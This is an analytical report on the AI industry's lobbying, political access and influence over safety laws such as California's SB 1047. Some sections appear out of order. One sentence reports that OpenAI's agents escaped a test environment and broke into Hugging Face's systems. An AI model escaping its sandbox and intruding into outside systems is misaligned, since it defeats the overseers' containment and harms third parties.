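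Companies can also win a fight while their position gets worse. Suppose a legislature rejects a mild reporting rule by 90 votes to 10 and, four years later, rejects a far stricter licensing law by 55 to 45. The companies won both times, but the stricter law came much closer to passing.

Polls mostly measure which side people take on an issue and are less informative about its salience, or how much it weighs in their votes. Salience matters because, as Callander points out, officials can ignore voters whose choice does not depend on the issue. Seventy percent of voters could favor AI safety tests for a decade without any legislator losing a seat over them, and leverage could rise or fall during that time while the poll result stayed the same.

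### What money buys

Baumgartner and his four co-authors drew their 98 issues from what lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002. They sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the latest issue she had handled. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped participants who wanted the same outcome into sides, and followed each issue for four years.

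The side with more of a given resource got what it wanted on 45 to 56 percent of the issues, depending on the resource. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more to campaigns won 47 percent. None of these results was statistically significant. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and failed efforts.

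This result has several causes. Heavy spending on one side tends to prompt spending on the other. Rich and poor groups often work for the same outcome, so they win or lose together. Existing law also reflects wealthy groups' earlier victories, and they may not need another. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of American banks, which tried for decades to stop credit unions from expanding and mostly lost. The credit unions had a friendly small-town image and a federal agency whose main job was to keep them financially sound.

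Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. When the richer side was defending existing law, it kept the law unchanged in six of seven cases. When the richer side wanted change, it got some in five of 12 cases, about the same as the 41 percent rate across all the issues. These are few cases, but they fit the general pattern that blocking a law is easier than passing one, and they suggest that the industry's money is more effective at blocking new state laws than at winning a federal override.

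The advantage also faded with time. In Baumgartner and colleagues' statistical model, moving defenders of existing law from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised their chance of success after two years from 76 to 94 percent. After four years the effect was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant for the side that wanted change. This is some evidence against Persistence, the premise that lost leverage is hard to regain, at least where the leverage comes from ordinary money.

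However, the study predates super PACs and averages over many obscure disputes. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups do influence which policies the government adopts. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), both findings can be true, because spending on the two sides cancels out overall while a few entrenched groups at the top get their way more often. If the largest AI companies have joined those few, the average result for 98 issues is a poor guide to their influence.

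### Six indicators

The signs in the table below all concern what legislators do or fail to do. Each would look different if the window were closing, staying open, or opening and shutting with events such as elections and accidents.

| Indicator | Closing | Staying open | Opening and shutting with events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fate of bills | A falling share of comparable bills becomes law, in good years and bad | The share stays about level | Bills pass in clusters after an accident or election and stall in between |
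| Strictness of the enacted law against the first proposal | Sponsors give up more each time | Sponsors give up about as much each time, or less | Laws are strict after an event and weak in quiet years |
| Time from a defeat to a successor law | Gaps lengthen until successors stop coming | Gaps stay short | Gaps depend on when the next event comes |
| Votes on overriding state law | Support for an override grows from vote to vote | Majorities against an override hold | Support swings with the news and the party in power |
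| Legislators who change position under threat | More of them drop or weaken bills | Few do | They retreat in quiet periods and return after an event |
| Bills never introduced | Strict proposals disappear while the problem remains | Legislators keep introducing strict proposals | Drafts wait and come forward after an event |

The share of bills that pass is hard to interpret without knowing how strict the bills were. A falling share may mean that backers have become more ambitious, and a rising one may mean that they ask only for what companies will accept. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz 1963) discusses this problem as the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term it takes from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, their passage does not show that the president has power over Congress. By the same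 reasoning, safety advocates who win every vote on bills that the companies helped to draft have not shown much leverage. First drafts are also an imperfect baseline for judging the final laws, since sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get, so it helps to compare enacted laws with one another as well.

Long gaps after a defeat are normal. Of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, 68 had seen no change after two years and 58 had seen none after four. A proposal for federal funding of newborn hearing tests circulated in Congress for about a decade before it passed. A successor law within two years is therefore quick, and a longer gap suggests a closing window only if the gaps after later defeats are longer still.

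Votes in Congress on overriding state AI laws may be the clearest evidence of the industry's leverage because every member goes on record. But party leaders decide whether to hold a vote, and members who reject a sweeping override may accept a narrow one. Two such votes can be fairly compared only if the proposals were similar.

A closing window is also easy to confuse with a lull between events. The years from 2023 to 2026 include only two national elections, which makes it hard to tell a trend from a cycle. The most useful comparison is between peaks, such as the strictest laws passed after two similar accidents three years apart.

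Changes of position under threat are harder to interpret. According to Bachrach and Baratz, a threat works only if the person knows what the other side wants, sees the penalty as a real loss, cares more about that loss than about what he would give up by complying, and believes the threat is serious. A president's threat to campaign against a congressman is useless if the congressman expects the campaigning to win him votes. Advertising by an unpopular industry could fail for the same reason.

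They also regard carrying out a threat as an admission of defeat, since the threat did not change the person's behavior. Punishing one person may still frighten others, or it may encourage them if the penalty turns out to be bearable. The number of legislators a super PAC defeats is therefore a weak measure of its power. A better measure is whether legislators who watched the campaign then abandon their own bills.

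Roll-call votes can fail to show a change of position. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally in Congress who voted as the lobbyist wanted but "did not twist arms" to bring others along. The lobbyist guessed that the congressman was hoping for campaign money from business, particularly high-tech companies. Whatever his motive, a vote count would have shown him as a firm supporter.

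### Bills that nobody introduces

Bachrach and Baratz complained that students of power looked only at decisions. They argued that a community's dominant values, procedures and institutions can also confine politics to "safe" issues by keeping other grievances from coming up, which they called nondecision-making. Their example, from an earlier study, is a small town with strong rural values, a tradition of deciding everything unanimously and few professionals among its leaders. School administrators there had serious complaints but kept them to themselves, so there were no proposals to vote down.

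A legislator who expects a super PAC to spend against her may privately decide not to draft a licensing bill. Her decision does not lower the share of bills that pass, because the bill is never introduced, and that share may even rise if only mild bills remain. If enough legislators did this, most of the other indicators could show no decline while leverage collapsed.

Research on lobbying has trouble with the same cases. Baumgartner and colleagues sampled issues that lobbyists were working on, and they acknowledge that an issue with no chance would never have entered the sample. Their finding that the richer side wins about half the time therefore applies only to issues that somebody thought worth lobbying on. According to a Cato Institute review of their book, they believe that money ensures a group can take part even when it doesn't win, and that the issues of the poor are missing from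 the congressional agenda.

Bachrach and Baratz concede that a nondecision is invisible, but they think researchers can see the grievance that never became an issue and the values and rules that held it back. For AI, researchers could look for drafts that circulated but found no sponsor, or for rules that are law in other countries but that no American legislator has proposed. Former legislators and their staff may be willing to explain why they did not propose certain rules. Researchers could also compare states. If legislators stop proposing audits where AI super PACs are active but continue elsewhere, fear of the super PACs is a likely reason.

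Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept fails to separate covert control by particular people from a general bias in the system, and that an ordinary study of decisions could do everything it requires. This is a serious difficulty for the closing-window argument. A legislator might fail to propose a licensing law because she fears an advertising campaign, thinks licensing would harm research, or is busy with housing. Only the first reason supports the Blocking premise, that companies use their resources to stop safeguards. The third is probably common, since more than 40 percent of the sides in the disputes that Baumgartner and colleagues studied faced a lack of interest, attention or support. A missing bill is good evidence of blocking only when someone can identify both the threat and a legislator who changed her plans because of it, though this test will miss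 some real cases.

### Misreading the record

National politics can move every indicator at once without any change in the industry's strength. In Baumgartner and colleagues' model, existing law had an 88 percent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not trying to change it, and a 29 percent chance if it was. They describe how the Clinton administration, after the November 2000 election, issued rules to protect workers from physical strain, which unions had sought for many years. The Republican Congress revoked the rules soon after George W. Bush took office. Employers had not become much stronger in those few months. Comparing AI bills before and after the Democratic victory of November 2026 could likewise make the effect of the election look like a change in the industry's strength. It is safer to compare legislators of the same party over time, or states where party control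 did not change.

A single incident can also mislead. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, lobbyists in Washington tried to tie almost anything to national security. The trade group for makers of road signs asked for more federal money, arguing that better signs would prevent traffic jams after a terrorist attack. Some groups got older proposals into security laws before normal politics returned. A strict AI law that passes a month after a disaster would show how much leverage its backers had that month, but it would be a poor guide to their leverage later.

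The industry's choice of fights also distorts its record. Baumgartner and colleagues met few lobbyists working on tax cuts in Clinton's last year, when the White House had other priorities, but business lobbyists put forward many such proposals under Bush. A group that avoids hopeless fights will do well in the ones it enters. If AI companies accept popular child-safety laws and spend heavily only against audit bills that already lack votes, their success rate will exaggerate their power.

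Campaign donations raise the same problem. Leech and colleagues note that groups often give to members of Congress who already agree with them or whose posts give them control over bills, so a friendly vote after a donation is weak evidence that the donation changed the vote. Election results can overstate donors' influence even more. Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates, 18 of them win, and it announces a 90 percent success rate. Sixteen of the winners were already leading by 20 points before it spent anything. Its candidates won two of the four close races, as chance would predict. The 90 percent figure is therefore no evidence that the money elected anyone, though the spending may still have influenced policy if other legislators believed the figure.

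Counting delay as a draw makes the industry look weaker than it is. If a legislature takes up 12 safeguard bills in a year, passes three, rejects three and postpones six, counting the postponed bills as draws makes the contest look even. But nine of the 12 bills put no new duty on any company that year, so the companies got everything they wanted on those nine. Baumgartner and colleagues scored outcomes this way, giving full marks to a group that defended existing law whenever the law did not change. If the legislature passes four of the postponed bills a year later, the score for the safeguards' supporters should rise to seven of 12, less a year of lost protection. By the same rule, when Congress postpones a bill that would override state laws, the delay is a win for those who want to keep those laws.

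The industry does not always cause the delay, though. Leech and colleagues followed an attempt to abolish a federal tax on telephone service that had nearly 100 groups behind it and no organized opposition. The bill passed the House with two votes against it, waited behind other priorities in the Senate and died there. An AI bill may likewise stall for lack of time, without strong opposition.

Disclosure rules can also make leverage look larger than it is if they count as binding limits. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examined laws on the data that companies use to train AI, including California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their datasets. They identified three ways for such a law to fall short:

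- Specification: the law asks for information that does not serve its purpose. A summary does not let a writer check whether the developer used her book.
- Enforcement: outsiders cannot easily tell whether the information is true. A model may have learned from a text without ever reproducing it.
- Outcome: the disclosure changes neither what developers do nor what the public understands.

They cover training data, and a rule on publishing safety tests may work better or worse. Such a rule is still a safeguard, but if ten states require developers to publish their safety plans, that does not limit what any developer may release. Someone who counts each of those laws as a victory could conclude that leverage is rising when backers have stayed on the lowest step of the scale, perhaps because it is the only one the companies will tolerate.

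## The industry's political resources and how much of them comes from AI

Lobbying totals are a poor measure of leverage, but they are directly relevant to the Growth premise. The quarterly disclosure reports cover the leading AI companies from 2023 to the autumn of 2026.

### Federal lobbying since 2023

AI developers started with almost no presence in Washington. Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, while Meta spent $5.1 million in the same quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023, according to Financial Times reporting cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Three years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia each reported their highest quarterly lobbying spending so far.

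Most of the 2025 figures in the table below come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a nonprofit that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics. For the third quarter, the figures for the three newcomers come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and Meta's comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The lower bounds for Google and Microsoft are the levels that UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) describes as usual for them.

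| Company | Q3 2023 ($ million) | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet in Q2 2026) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.3 | over 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 in all of 2024 | 1.9 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | just over 1 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.38 in all of 2023 | at most 1 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The older companies' spending rose slowly. Meta spent 16 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than three years before. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported that it had spent even more, $6.5 million, at the end of 2025. Alphabet's increase is probably smaller than it looks, because Issue One counts the whole parent company. Raw Story reported Issue One's count for 2025 as $16.62 million, or about $4.2 million a quarter, well above Axios' figure for Google in one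 of those quarters.

Eleven technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, up 10 percent from a year earlier, according to Issue One. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft accounted for about three quarters of what the six companies in the table spent in the second quarter. All three had large lobbying operations before language models drew legislators' attention, and much of this spending would happen even without AI.

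Spending has grown much more clearly among the newcomers. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, puts the three newcomers' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, half of it in 2026. POGO's total for the third quarter of 2026 is $7.5 million, but the filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. Comparisons between companies are therefore rough.

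POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) connects the latest rise with bipartisan criticism and the prospect of stricter regulation. The companies did face a good deal of both. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission has since demanded information about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. But both companies had already been raising their spending, from $1 million for OpenAI and $1.6 million for Anthropic in the first quarter (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). The companies' filings show that Nvidia, which also lobbied on 6G networks, quantum computing and export controls, accounted for about two thirds of the newcomers' increase between the second and third quarters.

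More than 500 organizations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as in 2023 but about the same as in 2024, according to a Financial Times count relayed by PYMNTS. The six large companies paid for 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, by Issue One's (2026) count, and 324 in the second, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet's number rose from 88 (Fortune, 2026) to 111. The other five companies together had slightly fewer lobbyists than before, so the growth in spending did not bring a general increase in the number of lobbyists.

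### Lobbying about AI and about everything else

None of these totals measures spending on AI alone, because the law does not require anyone to divide lobbying costs by subject. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, content moderation, digital taxes, trade and copyright, and would do so even if they had never trained an AI model.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* comes closer to isolating AI. Its reporters searched lobbying reports from 2019 to 2025 for AI-related words and added up what outside lobbying firms had earned from the clients in the matching reports. The firms earned almost $130 million in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. They had earned nearly $300 million since the start of 2023 and almost $420 million since 2019. That leaves about $120 million for 2019 to 2022,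 or $30 million a year, so AI-related income in 2025 was roughly four times the earlier average.

This estimate both overcounts and undercounts AI lobbying. If a client hires a firm to work on AI and taxes, the analysis counts the whole fee, and its search terms include autonomous cars, smart glasses and the internet of things. It leaves out the companies' own staff lobbyists, as well as paid advice that does not legally count as lobbying. For instance, Forbes Tate Partners helps the defense company TurbineOne with its AI messaging but is not registered to lobby for it, so neither has to disclose the fees.

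Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that there is no such thing as an AI client, because every client now has AI somewhere in its business. If lobbyists have begun to write "AI" on work they used to describe as health care or trucking, some of the fourfold increase comes from relabeling.

Not all of this money goes to opposing safeguards, either. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying filing lists the subjects a company raised but not which side it took. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's subjects included cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with one another. Anthropic's included chip export controls, a bill to make data-center developers pay for their own electricity,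 and the AI provisions of a child-safety bill. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute and advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, thinks the companies are trying about equally to deter regulation and to win government support for their industry.

Other industries also spend money against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 to protect copyright from AI training, and the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did. Mitch Glazier, who heads the recording group, told Bloomberg Government that the Trump administration had moved a long way towards his members' position between May and December 2025. So there is opposing money on copyright, at least, although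 Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which wants stricter rules, told reporters that all the money is on the side of no regulation. But the music industry's lobbyists have no reason to ask for safety audits, so their spending adds little to the pressure for the safeguards at issue here.

### The sums beside other industries and the companies' own wealth

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Frontier developers that work only on AI spend much less. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.64 million in the third quarter of 2026, a record for both. AARP, the association for older Americans, spent $3.9 million in the third quarter of 2023, more than the two companies combined. The recording industry spent $1.5 million that quarter, nearly as much as OpenAI did in its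 record quarter three years later.

The companies could easily afford to spend much more on politics. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion and capital spending of $34.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Its capital spending was about 5,900 times its lobbying spending, and it could multiply its lobbying budget by a hundred and still use less than 1 percent of its revenue. Nvidia's market value has risen about fivefold since the end of 2023.

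The money behind the industry has grown enormously, and a company that feels threatened could draw on it within weeks, which supports Growth. But the money has not protected companies from every official, which weakens the argument. In August 2026 Meta, which has the largest lobbying budget of any company, agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health.

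### Access to the White House

The Trump administration has appointed industry leaders to the White House advisory council on AI, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen. According to Issue One, Zuckerberg was appointed hours after juries in California and New Mexico found Meta negligent in cases about children. Issue One also says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026.

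Executives have also given money to causes the president cares about. Several paid towards his reconstruction of the East Wing of the White House. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. That is nearly seven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. (The same couple are among the largest funders of Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network.)

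The timing alone doesn't establish Issue One's view that the industry bought the appointments and favors. Trump came to office wanting light regulation and fast data center construction, and he might have chosen the same advisers without the industry's money. The industry can clearly explain its problems to the president in person, which a state legislator with an audit bill cannot do.

The industry has had a similar advantage in Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The 21 witnesses, who testified for about 15 hours in total, overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they taught senators what AI is, what it will do and which kinds of regulation are realistic. Her close reading of the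 testimony can show which ideas the witnesses offered, but not whether those ideas changed a senator's mind.

AI policy experts think this sort of influence matters more than direct pressure. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 of them about how companies could shift US policy in their favor. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems legislators take up), 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned funding and other ties that shape academic research. These counts measure what the experts worry about, and 17 interviews is a small sample.

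Political access becomes less useful when the person who granted it changes his mind or loses power. In June 2026 the federal government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, PYMNTS reported, even though Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than it ever had. A seat on a presidential council will also help little with the Democratic committee chairs who take over in January 2027. The industry can hire new lobbyists to reach them, but the advantage it has built since 2025 depends on one administration.

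### Economic weight

David Sacks warned in 2025 that restraining AI could bring a recession, pointing to the scale of the industry's investment. Meta alone expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of them related to computing. Policymakers in many countries now treat AI as central to their growth plans, and *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives governments a reason to side with the companies.

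In Callander's account of political weight, data centers help most with coverage, because a company that builds in Iowa and New Mexico matters to the members of Congress from those states. Meta has run a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign presenting its data centers as good for farming towns there.

Data centers do less to increase the number of people who support the industry or to improve its public message. Meta's workforce fell by 15 percent in the year to September 2026, to 66,775 people, while the company was spending record amounts on equipment. Data centers are also a poor message because many residents near the sites are hostile to them. The industry's economic weight therefore grows with investment, while the number of people who would vote to protect it may not grow at all.

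This sort of influence also disappears if the spending does. A region that depends on a building boom will protect the builders while the boom lasts. Officials who fear a recession in 2026 are reacting to the companies' construction budgets, and would react the same way if the companies were building houses or pipelines instead of data centers.

### Studies that map the industry's influence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* is the most systematic attempt to list the industry's methods. Regulatory capture means that regulators consistently adopt the policies the regulated companies prefer. Birhane and colleagues identified 27 mechanisms, drawing on earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies and on months of weekly discussions of news reports. They sorted the mechanisms into five groups: direct influence on policy (such as lobbying and donations), conflicting roles (such as officials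 who own shares in companies they oversee), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

The researchers then tested the list on 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set they had collected themselves. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around three global AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025, sampled from 181 suitable articles. Two people read each article independently, marked every mechanism they saw, and settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances. The most common groups of mechanisms were influence over public debate and evasion of the law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

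Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The researchers chose their own articles because they concerned attempts to influence regulation, so the Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary news coverage. Even in the Reuters sample, they found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 articles.

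That share is high partly because the definitions are broad. "Hyping technologies" and "playing victim" count as mechanisms of capture, but a company that complains publicly about a rule may be right that the rule is bad. The categories were also hard to apply. Before discussion, two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had agreed on none. By its own account, the study is descriptive and does not measure whether any mechanism changed a regulation. The paper still calls on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes well beyond what a count of news reports can support.

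One of their results bears on Growth. The Reuters articles from the first two periods contained about two mechanisms each, and those from early 2025 contained about three. The industry may have become more politically active, or reporters may have become more interested in its political activity. The sample ends before Congress took up the moratorium and before the AI super PACs existed.

The European Union is a useful comparison because companies there could not threaten legislators with super PACs. Negotiators settled most of the AI Act, the first comprehensive binding AI law, in late 2023 under heavy lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that obtained documents from the process, concluded that the companies had reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for key products, as Birhane and colleagues report. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the legal scholar Sandra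 Wachter for the view that lobbying produced broad carve-outs in Article 6(3), which lets some systems in sensitive fields avoid the strict rules for high-risk AI. The act passed anyway. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The companies had asked for simpler rules, but governments had their own reasons to agree, including a wish to attract investment. Europe's early law therefore survived, but the Omnibus delayed its most demanding duties before they had ever applied.

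### Power that comes from AI itself

Almost all the political influence described so far comes from ordinary money, as an oil company's does, rather than from using AI. None of the 27 mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues list requires a company to use AI. Anthropic pays its lobbyists with money from selling AI or from investors who expect it to become valuable, but the lobbyists do the same job they would do for a bank. Meta's money comes mainly from advertising.

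Persuasion is the best-documented candidate for a political resource that comes from AI itself. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more impressive because the donors gave up money, whereas a reported change of opinion may not last.

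That shows that AI can persuade people, but not whether anyone has used it to influence a law. A campaign would also have to get voters to talk to a machine, and voters who know that an AI company is behind it may be wary. Most importantly, developers sell access to this ability. If a safety group can rent the same model as a super PAC, AI makes persuasion cheaper for both, and the side with more money keeps its advantage. To gain a power that its rivals could not buy, a developer would have to keep its most persuasive model for itself or secretly make the models it sells favor its interests.

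The AI-generated news site that Barnett cites is almost the only evidence that companies have used AI for political ends. Legislators worried early about AI in campaigns, and one of the six hearings Leach studied dealt with election deepfakes. But deepfakes help whoever makes them, which may well include candidates who want to regulate the industry.

Dependence on AI, the other possible source of such power, is harder to judge because it builds up without any single decision. Birhane and colleagues write that governments already rely deeply on the large technology companies' infrastructure. They are especially concerned about plans to replace civil servants with AI systems, since an agency that lost its experts would also lose the people who could check a company's claims about its products. This is a short-term version of the process that Kulveit and colleagues predict for the state as a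 whole. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, compares the government's position to its relationship with defense suppliers, which can become awkward when there are only one or two.

Several frontier AI developers compete for US federal contracts and badly want the government as a customer. Tony Samp, a lobbyist for OpenAI and other companies, told the Financial Times that Washington is both a gigantic potential customer and "a public validator of new technology approaches." A company that needs the government's approval has less room to threaten it. When officials stopped the launch of Fable in June 2026, the supplier had to wait.

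More than 140 startups led by the investor Y Combinator signed a letter opposing the bill, according to From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the startups feared companies such as Meta would stop publishing their models to avoid liability, leaving smaller firms with nothing to build on.

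Wiener responded by adding the $100 million test to the bill's threshold, which had been based only on computing power. He said he was not trying to cover startups, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Before a committee hearing on June 18, he also exempted openly licensed models from the shutdown duty, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. An early version of another change made people who modified a model responsible for it once their fine-tuning used a quarter of the original computing power, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Wiener later settled on a flat $10 million threshold, and the bill's campaign stressed in its *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could lower it.

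Anthropic asked for the largest set of changes. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's spending committee that it would support the bill only if legislators adopted all of its amendments. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its own leaders had spent months on a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic warned that state officials might therefore impose rules that did not work and lock the industry into them.

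Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each large developer would write and publish its own safety plan, and the state would punish it for lying about the plan. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic acknowledged that courts would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI developers owe a duty of care because they can train models to refuse such uses.

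Wiener accepted part of this in August. The table compares the main requests with the bill that the legislature finally passed.

| Request | Who made it | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only models that cost over $100 million | Startups | Accepted |
| Apply the shutdown duty only to copies the developer controls | Open-source developers | Accepted |
| Exempt fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million | Open-source developers; Anthropic | Accepted |
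| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Anthropic, among others | Accepted |
| Weigh the quality of the safety plan when judging reasonable care | Anthropic | Accepted |
| Remove a rule on uniform pricing for computing power | Anthropic | Accepted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Partly accepted: a smaller board and an existing agency took over some of its work |
| Let the state sue mainly after harm occurs | Anthropic | Partly accepted: court orders were still possible earlier |
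| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Anthropic | Rejected: 72 hours |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Anthropic | Rejected |
| Protect only direct employees who report problems | Anthropic | Rejected |

The change to the lawsuit provision mattered most. After the August amendments, the bill no longer allowed the attorney general to sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. The final text kept exceptions for imminent threats and court orders.

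The changes did not satisfy critics outside the large companies. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called them "more about optics than substance" because they addressed the concerns of a couple of leading companies but did little for academics and open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

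## Blocking one bill: the SB 1047 veto and the California laws that followed

The industry first fought hard over a safeguard for frontier developers in California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both chambers passed it by wide margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later, he signed a narrower bill, also by Wiener. The episode bears on the Blocking and Persistence premises of the closing-window argument, because a single veto point stopped the first bill but a narrower one later became law.

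### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. When a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million. If prices halved from that level, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, so the cost test would have limited the duties to the most expensive models as prices fell. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (adjusted it with further training) would have taken on the same duties if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

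The bill required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the company would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The public would get a redacted copy. The shutdown duty applied only to training and to copies the developer controlled, not to copies that others had downloaded.

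The bill's strictest provisions concerned "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from certain crimes committed by a model with little human oversight; or other harms of similar gravity. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing it. No official would have had to approve a release, which put the bill one step below licensing on a scale that starts with requiring developers to publish documents.

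The bill would have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Developers would also have had to tell the attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours. Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers would have been protected from punishment for reporting dangers. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. That rule would have applied to computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

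SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. These penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could also have asked a court to order a company to comply. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved state regulations updating the computing threshold. The bill also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

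The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members in June 2024 that these requirements were "not onerous", since developers already claimed to do most of what the bill would require. Wiener made the same case when he called the bill a light-touch version of the companies' voluntary commitments, which, unlike the bill's requirements, the companies could drop at any time.

### The amendments of 2024

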